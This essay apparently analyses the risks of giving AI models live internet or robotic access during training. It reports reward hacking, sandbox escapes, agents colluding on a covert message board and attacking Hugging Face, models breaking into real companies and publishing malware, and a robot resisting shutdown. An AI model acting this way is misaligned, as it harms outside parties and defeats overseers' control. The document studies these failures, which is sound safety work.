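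Other studies found that such habits can spread beyond programming. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI model that learned to cheat on software tests became more deceptive about its tools as training went on, while a comparison model became less so. Developers may not notice these changes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), harmful behaviour sometimes carried over to new environments even though scores on standard tests barely moved.

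*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that had the same pretraining. The model whose later training relied on reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, against 0.6% for the other. Their later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause. Removing opportunities to cheat cut exploits by 87.7% across the benchmark without reducing success at the tasks. In one task, for example, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, but it solved the task honestly when it could no longer reach the file. During training, removing these opportunities should also prevent a model from earning rewards for using them.

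Reinforcement learning can also teach good habits. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, it taught a model to investigate problems more thoroughly. On a test of 100 problems, the model then solved 18 that it had previously failed and failed only one that it had previously solved. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness, which is a reason to do safety training before giving a model access. Applying these results to live access is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because none of the experiments rewarded models for getting past a network restriction.

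### Harmful actions that earn no reward

*The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful actions that models take during training and that the reward does not require. The models practised ordinary programming problems, and a computer ran their programs to calculate the reward. The researchers also gave each model a message about its situation. In one message, a developer named Danny said he would never find a better job unless a results file showed a score of at least 0.9. One model, Qwen3-14B, included code in its solution that wrote 0.9 into the file.

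In the most striking result, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, behaved riskily in 74.4% of training runs when the message contained only background information. The researchers wrote 36 such messages and did three runs with each. A run lasted at most 20 training steps and counted as risky if a harmful action occurred at least once. This way of counting can make a rare action look common. If each step involved 32 programs, the batch size the researchers list, a full run would contain 640. A 0.2% chance of harm in each program would then make about 72% of runs risky. The actual rate per program may have been much higher, but it can't be determined from the 74.4% figure.

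Llama was also an outlier, as the other seven models behaved riskily in 3.3% to 29.2% of runs under the same conditions. Some of the background messages were also close to requests for harm. One described a company's secret plan and added that "maybe you should do something for the competitor company".

The experiment doesn't show that training caused the behaviour. When the researchers extended training to 60 steps in a case where the message explicitly told the model to leak data, rewarding correct code reduced the share of harmful programs to a low level. They explain that the model tended to write harmful code instead of a solution, so it failed the tests. Adding a reward for following instructions raised the share, as expected, since the instructions were to leak data.

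In another experiment, the researchers let the models explore by putting the background messages in a file they could find with ordinary computer commands. The share of risky runs rose from 3.3% to 84.2% for one model and from 5.8% to 69.2% for another, though the prompt had also told the models to consider everything they found. All the models were small, and Zhang and colleagues expect these risks to appear only sporadically under current practice. But they note that several open-source training programs run model-written code without any sandbox.

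### When risk is highest

For language models, live access is probably more dangerous later in training than at the start. Even at the start, their exploration is not random, because reinforcement learning begins with a pretrained model that already favours likely outputs, as *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) explains. A weak model on a network will mostly mistype commands and fail to log in, but a strong model late in training may be able to break into a server, as some models did in 2026.

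A simple way to compare the stages is to treat risk as a product:

risk = capability × misdirection × reach

Misdirection here means how far a model's aims and habits differ from what its developers want. The numbers below are invented to show how the product of misdirection and reach changes. In this example, the model has live access throughout training, which counts as a reach of 1, and its reach rises to 10 when many people start using copies of it.

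| Stage | Capability | Misdirection | Reach | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use of tools | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Midway through training | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Late training, before final checks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Small trial of the finished model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Wide release | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 |

The risk peaks late in training, because capability grows faster than misdirection falls. A rule that kept the model offline at first and connected it midway would restrict it when it was least dangerous. The restriction should therefore last until developers have finished safety training and checked the result. If they did the safety training first and most of its effect lasted, late misdirection might be only 0.1, which would make the risk 0.08, the same as at the start.

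This formula doesn't work for a heavy robot. At the start of training, the robot's capability score would be close to zero, and so would the calculated risk, yet its arm can break a person's ribs by accident. The danger depends more on the force of its motors, how erratically it moves and how close people are. A robot learning from scratch has its full strength before it has learned to control its movements, so early restriction makes much more sense for it than for a language model.

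### Postponing the first mistakes

One objection to keeping models away from the real world during training is that they will have to encounter it eventually. If that happens only after release, they will make their first mistakes in the real world when they are stronger and more people depend on them. Amodei and colleagues recommended simulation but thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot capture every complex situation. They also warned that a system in unfamiliar conditions can perform badly while remaining confident. A robot that learned to clean factory floors, for example, might use the same harsh products in an office.

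Saunders and colleagues' work offers another reason to encounter problems early. They suggested using agents that explore aggressively and run into many catastrophes early, because an agent that makes frequent mistakes provides more examples per hour of supervision. In their scheme, however, an overseer blocks these catastrophes before they happen.

The objection is a good reason to test a model in the real world before release, but the testing need not happen during reinforcement learning. Developers can freeze the model's weights and let it use live websites with a few users, limits on how quickly it can act, and a person to approve anything irreversible. The model will still make mistakes, but a successful cheat will not become a habit, because the model isn't being rewarded for it. In the invented figures above, a small trial has a risk of 0.09, compared with 0.40 for late training with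 the same access.

Such a trial can easily miss rare mistakes. If a harmful action has a one-in-a-million chance at each step, a trial of 10,000 steps has only about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion steps after release would produce about 1,000 instances on average. Ten million steps of live training would almost certainly have exposed the problem, but would have produced about ten instances. That might be acceptable if the action were submitting a form twice, but not if it were breaking into a hospital's network. A trial of three million steps with frozen weights would also have about a 95% chance of revealing the action, with three instances on average. The objection therefore applies mainly to developers who keep a model offline throughout training and then release it after a short trial.

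## What happened when models in development reached the live internet

OpenAI trained a language model with live access to the web as early as 2021. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only browser. It could send a search query to Bing, follow a link, scroll, look for a phrase on a page and copy a passage to cite. It could not fill in a form, so its live access was read-only. The model learned to browse by imitating people, and the researchers trained it further on people's judgements of which of two answers was better.

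The WebGPT paper considers a model that can also fill in web forms, which could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. No human demonstrator had done this, but reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behaviour if the model ever stumbled on it. The paper judges the risk from WebGPT very low because the browser didn't offer such actions and the model seemed far too weak to get around that limit. Since a stronger model might manage it, the paper says the burden of proof for giving models web access should grow with their capabilities, even during training. It suggests tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early.

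The companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes models as having no internet access during training. This was already untrue of WebGPT and is untrue of some recent models. OpenAI deliberately gave models web access in some of its 2026 training runs, and in others the models got access the company had meant to withhold.

### From training runs to Hugging Face

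In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. For many tasks, it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents (separate running copies of a model). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents obtained both. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on a shared internal service asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and left their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also got past the boundary between their sandboxes and the internet, and they used the board to tell others how.

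Runs with permission to use the web also had problems. In a run on 13 May, an agent searching for a missing file used an outside user's login credential that was exposed online, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp their significance. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, 40 days after the first successful unintended access in its timeline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this period as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

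OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The agents got out again the next day. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Most of the later intrusion came from one of the internal research models. It had trained while the first message board existed, and its agents built a new one.

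Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for some of the company's internal systems. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

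Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### Open connections and deliberate access

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs. In each case, the model had to find a flag in a fictional network and was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular,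 had left a connection open.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into more of its systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

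The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until 24 July, the day after it began its review. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some runs with internet access. SecurityWeek reports that these included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system and which went unnoticed for about seven months. According to OpenAI (2026), an OpenAI model also attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests, again because the site's name matched that of a fictional target.

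The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The institute told them which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. KRDO reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, and another company's models took the rest. Mythos 5 accounted for most of the affected runs. Monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

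Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes an earlier test in which researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted environment. It succeeded and sent a message to a researcher, but it also published details of what it had done online. The escape is evidence of capability, since the model was following instructions, while the publication is better evidence of how it behaves once it has access.

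### Mistakes on ordinary websites

In the cases Anthropic published on 9 October, models used the web in much more ordinary ways. They submitted real forms, worked around restrictions on data that normally required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on their own web tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Search Engine Journal reports that in one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

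Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention forms. In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone matching the suspect's description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic provisionally believes the model was inventing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September.

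Haiku 4.5 is a small, inexpensive model, but submitting a form takes no technical skill. Even a model that could never break out of a sandbox can send false information to the police if its browser can submit forms. The WebGPT researchers were therefore right to treat the inability to submit forms as a protection in itself.

| Case | Stage | How the model got access | What it affected | Time until the developer or tester noticed |
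|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research models, May–June | Mostly training, with some evaluation | Gained by the models in some runs, granted in others | An internal service and outside users' credentials | One team noticed in late May; a security incident followed after 40 days |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | Gained by the models | Hugging Face's servers and private code, and an OpenAI research cluster | 11 days |
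| Claude Opus 4.6, January | Evaluation | Left open by mistake | A third party's systems | About seven months |
| Three other Claude models, from April | Evaluation | Left open by mistake | Three organisations, plus other systems that ran the malicious software | Up to about three or four months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Evaluation | Granted | Outside accounts and services | Three days |
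| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Training | Gained by the model | An outside chatbot, which the model questioned | Within five days |
| Anthropic's October report | Evaluation and internal use | Granted | Real forms, databases, a university server and a police tip line | 72 days for the police tip |

### Estimating how often it happens

Anthropic's July figures give a rate of 6 in 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. That rate is less precise than it looks, because four of the six runs repeated one evaluation and attacked the same company. Counting each of the three incidents once gives about 2 in 100,000. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.4 to 6 in 100,000, even if the search had missed nothing.

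This rate may not apply to training. At 4 in 100,000, the roughly 64,000 attempts in the *OpenThoughts-Agent* analysis would produce between two and three break-ins, but the estimate comes from tests that explicitly told models to attack computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that such tests favour persistence and creativity in probing the surroundings and getting around obstacles. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. In OpenAI's reconstruction of its own incident, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The Claude models had also received false information about their internet access, and the runs that led to incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

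All of this suggests the rate would be lower in ordinary training, but ordinary tasks can also cause problems. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not reach. It tried to break through the network restriction and failed.

The figure could also be too low. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, though a connection may not have been open in all of them, or the model may not have found it. Its first search also missed some runs that did have access. In the UK institute's test, where every run had access, the rate of unsanctioned behaviour was about 8% (10 ÷ 122), roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate. But the institute counted actions such as registering accounts with outside services, while Anthropic's rate covers break-ins.

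After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million records, including many from reinforcement learning. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. They involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the records searched. This rate is of little use for predicting what models would do with live access, because most of the records showed no sign of such access. A useful estimate for training would need to count only ordinary tasks with a live connection and be updated as training changed the model.

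### Task scores and broader aims

Companies have mostly interpreted these incidents as models narrowly pursuing a task. In its first account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out, with some caution, what it could do. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

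The details of the Hugging Face attack support this reading up to a point. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the test also checked whether a model had found the flag in the intended way. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the extra check, so the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

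Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access, credentials and information that might help the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. This looks like a small example of instrumental convergence, though the agents may not have wanted power for its own sake. They had shared a board for days with other agents that had similar problems, and a credential that helped one could help the rest. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

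The narrow reading is probably right about where the behaviour started, but it is less reassuring than it seems. An agent that is only trying to pass a test has no reason to leave Hugging Face alone if it believes the answers are there, even though it has no reason to harm the company. Thorstad objects that a system can value power and still refuse to rob a bank. That applies to the agents that declined, but the ones that continued had either not learned that restraint or could be talked out of it. In one exchange, an agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on an outside company's servers, but did so after another agent gave it permission.

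### Faulty environments and faulty models

In July, Anthropic regarded its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had received false information, and it thought they arguably had reasonable grounds for treating the real internet as a simulation. By September, it instead attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

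Much of the evidence came from rerunning the models from points in the original records and changing what they saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. This suggests that the evidence was clear enough for the model to understand and that something about the run itself led the model to misinterpret it.

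Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model was significantly less likely to continue. Better instructions would therefore have helped Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three were tested in the same environment, so the difference must come from the models. These percentages may not apply outside the simulation, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

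The environment still mattered a great deal. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the internet connection had been closed. That seems almost certainly right, because the models did not have to break out of anything. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after trying and failing to abandon its task, so a working way to stop might also have prevented the attack. OpenAI had tried to isolate its models, but they found previously unknown weaknesses in the isolation. The UK institute deliberately gave its models access, so closing the connection would have defeated the purpose of the test.

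Monitoring cannot entirely make up for a badly behaved model. OpenAI calculated that its existing monitor for models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but OpenAI was not running it on those evaluations. When Anthropic tested a similar monitor on its own incidents, it missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to classify the internet as simulated.

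### Limited harm and the possibility of worse

The known damage was fairly limited. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and Anthropic described the effects of the cases in its October report as minimal. The Philadelphia police agreed that their safeguards had limited the impact of the false tip, but called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot", and Fortune (2026) called the company's disclosure terrifying.

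The reason the harm stayed small partly determines how much weight to give the warning. In several cases, other people's defences limited the harm. The public registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious software, a spam filter caught the police tip, and Hugging Face contained the attack on its own servers. A website with weaker defences might have suffered more harm.

Luck probably also played a part. Anthropic's internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, which the company initially cited as a reason for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that run, it continued the attack in most cases. A single reassuring outcome is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would usually do. The reruns support the warning more strongly than the observation that models are becoming more capable, because they involve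 the same model in nearly the same situation. They do not show how much damage the model would have done by continuing.

### The evidence about training

Most of these incidents happened in evaluations, and only two of the cases in the table involve training. One is OpenAI's set of runs in May and June. The other began on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The incident was part of the background to the company's decision to keep its most advanced models off the live internet during training.

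The runs in May and June are more informative because they offer some evidence that training strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI later examined one of the runs that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. As the run went on, agents more often searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this. Forbidden communication between agents also became more common. The main criticism in OODA Loop's *What Happened* is that the models learned to share ways of cheating during ordinary training, without the excuse of a cybersecurity test.

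This is consistent with the studies in which reward hacking carried over from one task to another, but it does not prove that the training caused the attack. OpenAI says only that reinforcement may have contributed. Most of the evidence about the training runs also comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out May and June.

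Anthropic came closer to testing the cause by training a large Claude model on 80 real training tasks that its staff or monitoring systems had identified as possible to cheat on. The resulting model was willing to break out of a simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies to get a better score. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so none of this involved the real internet.

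The experiment complicates the case for keeping models offline, because a model can apparently learn to break rules from flawed tasks without reaching a real website. Cutting off live access during such training would protect outsiders for that period, but the model could still break rules when it first used the real web. Fixing the flawed tasks is therefore a separate and large job. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the collections it was using.

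Live access may still make the problem worse by giving a model more ways to cheat successfully. But Anthropic searched 481 million records, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no break-ins during training comparable to the four in its evaluations. This doesn't show that live access is safe, because the search did not cover other companies and Anthropic's models may have had few opportunities to reach the internet during training.

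None of the incidents happened near the start of a model's training. Even the "early" version of Opus 4.6 could carry out a long cyberattack. The cases from May, June and September count as early training only in the broader sense used for language models, and they provide no direct evidence about a model taking its first actions.

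## What changes when the system controls a physical body

Unlike the models that got onto the live internet in 2026, which affected data, accounts and servers, a robot can physically touch people. Some robots now improve by practising on real hardware. How dangerous this is in early training depends a great deal on what the robot has already learned when it starts practising.

### How robots learn today

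Most new robot models start by training on images and text from the web and on recordings of people controlling robots remotely (teleoperation), not by moving at random. Operators then demonstrate the particular task, and the robot attempts it alone only after learning to imitate them.

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence added practice to this recipe. Its model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. Two-armed robots then practised folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and during some attempts an expert watched and took over by remote control when the robot went wrong.

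From these labels, a second network learned to predict how many steps remained until the robot finished its task. The training program could then calculate the advantage of any stretch of movement, meaning the number of steps it saved compared with the prediction:

advantage = steps remaining before − steps taken − steps remaining after

Suppose the network predicts 100 remaining steps, the robot takes 50, and the network then predicts 30. The new predicted total is 80 steps, 20 fewer than expected, so the movement's advantage is 20. If the second prediction were 70, the advantage would be −20. The model trained on both good and bad movements, each labeled by whether its advantage passed a threshold. When the robot is working, its software sets the label to "positive" so that the model produces the better kind of movement. Human corrections were always labeled positive, on the assumption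 that experts correct robots well.

Four robots practiced folding T-shirts and shorts without human corrections, making 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and the number of items they folded per hour rose by 50%. Practice on box assembly also had two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round but was double its starting level after the second. Practice more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and a more varied set of laundry. The robots could then make espresso for 13 hours straight.

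*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) shows more clearly how much a robot can do before it learns from its own attempts. After training on demonstrations, robots succeeded at five tasks 36.3% of the time on average. Further training with human corrections raised this to 81.0%, and learning from their own successful attempts raised it to 97.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from actions that people supplied.

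The robots in these projects behaved much less erratically in their first hours of practice than a robot that learns from scratch. A robot that succeeds 36% of the time still makes many mistakes, but most are probably clumsy attempts at the task. Amin and colleagues describe their robots' exploration as largely greedy, since the robots depend on small random variations and human interventions to find anything new. This limits dangerous surprises, but the robots also learn little about situations nobody has set up for them.

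### Movements that nobody can undo

A simulator can restore the starting state after every attempt. On real hardware, ground coffee can't be turned back into beans, and someone has to lay out the next shirt. Physical Intelligence and the builders of the larger fleet both relied on people to reset the scene. If every box-assembly attempt had used the full ten minutes allowed, the 1,920 attempts would have taken 320 hours of robot time, not counting the time needed to flatten boxes between attempts.

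Most mistakes waste only time and materials, but an injured person cannot be restored to an earlier state. In a 2026 essay on physical AI safety, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson call direct contact with the environment the most dangerous property of such systems because its consequences are often irreversible. Software can also do irreversible harm, for example by publishing a stolen secret, but it usually has backups, and a company can rebuild a server or replace a stolen password.

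Developers also can't reproduce a physical situation exactly. Anthropic could rerun its models from points in the records of its 2026 incidents. After a robot accident in a kitchen, investigators could replay the commands and the camera footage, but they could not recreate the same kitchen with the same people moving in the same way. It would be harder for them to tell whether the accident came from a recurring tendency in the system or from chance.

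People may also be too slow to prevent the harm. Physical Intelligence's robots carry out 50 commands a second. If a person takes a quarter of a second to react, the robot completes about 12 more commands, and a gripper moving at one metre per second travels another 25 centimetres. A similar delay affects the data in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. When an operator marks an attempt as a failure, the training program ignores the last third of a second of the recording, because the robot may already have failed by then. Saunders and colleagues could slow down their Atari games for the human overseer, but this isn't possible with physical events such as a pan falling.

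Some protections, such as fences and force limits, work without a human having to react. They work well against collisions, but Alt and colleagues point out that existing standards cover only immediate harm from impact. A robot could hand a knife to a toddler without exceeding a force limit. The right amount of force also depends on the situation, since chest compressions that break a rib can save someone whose heart has stopped but would injure a healthy person.

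### Acting without a person's help

A language model without a body can move physical objects only through people or through machines that are already automated. The people it relies on can refuse, ask questions or call the police. Suppose a harmful plan needs five people, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all five go along is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Robots that could do the same work would remove those five chances to stop the plan, unless the robots' own models refused.

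However, people are an unreliable safeguard. A lawsuit against Google alleges that its Gemini chatbot sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. If the allegation is true, the man's judgement did not stop him from going, and the plan failed because the truck he waited for never came. Other people might help with a harmful plan without knowing it, such as a courier who delivers a sealed package.

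Alt and colleagues apply the same argument to governments. Coups have needed soldiers willing to carry them out, and an automated army could reduce the number of people who have to agree from thousands to a few at the top. This forecast concerns armies that have replaced most of their soldiers, so it has little bearing on a robot learning a household task such as folding shirts.

Today's robots are also too unreliable to replace people in a long plan. The best result in *Learning from Fleet Experience* for packing a phone and its accessories into a box was a 98.3% success rate, in a scene people had prepared. A plan with 50 steps of that reliability, where any failure ruins the whole plan, would succeed about 42% of the time. At the 81.0% average the robots reached before learning from their own experience, it would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. Human intermediaries therefore still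 matter a great deal for complicated physical tasks, but fairly modest gains in reliability could change this quickly.

### When a robot carries its own computer

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots send camera images and joint positions to a model in the cloud, which sends back their next movements. If the developer turns off the cloud servers, the robots receive no new instructions. A robot that runs the model on its own computer can keep working after it loses its connection. Current models are small enough for this. The main parts of the Physical Intelligence model have about 4.9 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, they would take up just under 10 gigabytes.

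Alt and colleagues note that once such robots are in warehouses, hospitals and homes, stopping or altering them may require visiting each place. A permanent connection would let the developer do this remotely, but it could also let attackers hijack the robots, and it would create privacy problems. Robots are also harder to monitor. If a robot acts 50 times a second, a monitor that takes two seconds to check a movement would be 100 commands behind.

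Even a working off switch may not make a robot safe. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a drone in the air needs somewhere to land, and a robot carrying a pot of boiling water has to put it down first. After the stop, developers can reinstall an earlier version of the software, but that doesn't undo what the robot did to the room. The fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* restarts failed programs automatically, but people still repair the hardware and reset the scene.

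These difficulties apply mainly to mobile robots after release. A robot in early training usually has staff nearby who can cut its power, and its battery will run down even if they don't. Software that has copied itself to unknown servers could be much harder to find than a person-sized robot.

### Evidence and forecasts

Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social ones. Their strongest evidence comes from tests of actual robots. They cite experiments in which researchers jailbroke AI-controlled robots, using prompts that led the models to ignore their safety restrictions. They also report that commercial robots revealed proprietary information in response to simple prompts. Studies found that older industrial robots can reduce employment, but this is only indirect evidence about robots that run on newer models.

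The more dramatic examples of harm from robots are forecasts or thought experiments, such as a jammed swarm of robots that runs people over while trying to free itself, a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ, and a coup that uses robots. Many of the informational and social risks also exist without a body. A chatbot can spread misinformation or discriminate against someone, and a robot adds mobile cameras, microphones and the ability to injure the person it misjudges.

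In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider a more extreme combination. They examine what could happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a person can, controlled robots that move around, handle objects well and carry powerful computers. In one scenario, hijacked robots, vehicles and drones deliver explosives to fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads and railways to keep help from arriving. About a million people live or work in the area, which handles a third of American container capacity.

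The scenario in the RAND paper has not happened. The paper's evidence concerns the conditions that would make it possible, such as the growing numbers of robots and AI users and the known weaknesses of machines that attackers can reach through a network. According to the paper, experts disagree on when AGI will arrive, and the benefits of robots will probably outweigh their risks in most settings. The scenario also depends as much on the network as on the robots' bodies, because the attacker has to find a weakness that many robots share and send instructions to all of them. Without a connection, the same robots would be much harder to turn into an army.

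Alt and colleagues make the broadest forecasts of the three. They suggest that robots could remove their own safety mechanisms, tamper with the hardware that determines their reward, and eventually build copies of themselves. They describe these forecasts as their current intuitions, and they have an interest in the subject being seen as important because they are starting a research group on it. Tampering is the most relevant to early training because a robot only needs to be able to reach its own sensors or controls. Self-replication seems much further off, because the robots in the largest of these training projects still depended on people for repairs.

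### Tests and injuries

Some tests of robots that run on language models support the nearer concerns. Alt and colleagues cite real-world trials in which text on posters and bags bypassed a robot's safety mechanisms under different lighting and from different angles. In Butter-Bench, a 2025 test of language models controlling a robot, Anthropic's Claude photographed confidential material and gave the picture to the user, although the model refuses to reveal secrets in text. Researchers have also reported that a language model controlling a physical robot resisted shutdown, even when instructed to allow it. These tests all used trained models, so they do not measure how a robot behaves while it is still learning.

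Real injuries provide even less evidence about training, because the reports concern robots in ordinary use. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots. Injuries can rise without a robot hitting anyone. If robots bring goods to workers faster, for example, the workers may hurt themselves by lifting and reaching more often. The reports also cannot by themselves separate the effect of the robots from other changes in the workplace.

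The best-known death occurred in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver was behind the wheel. Uber was not using each trip as a reinforcement learning attempt, but the case illustrates the limits of human supervision during development. In 2026, delivery robots in ordinary use smashed two bus shelters in Chicago within a week.

None of these injuries or accidents involved a robot during reinforcement learning. This is only mildly reassuring, because few robots learn on hardware, and those that do usually work in prepared spaces with trained staff. Research papers on them also focus on success rates and speed. The low number of known injuries may therefore reflect how little time ordinary people have spent near robots in training.

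### A body as a limit

The main reply to all these worries is that a robot is slow and expensive, can be in only one place, and needs power and repairs. People nearby will notice if it starts breaking things. One robot can kill someone, but it would struggle to harm thousands of people before somebody stopped it.

Software has few of a robot's physical limits. In one of the 2026 incidents, an Anthropic model scanned thousands of targets, and a robot would have had to travel to each of them. Copying a program costs almost nothing, whereas every additional robot needs motors, a battery and physical space.

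A body can therefore limit a system's reach. During early training, giving a model an arm bolted to a bench would usually be safer for the public than giving it a live browser, though perhaps not for people working near the arm.

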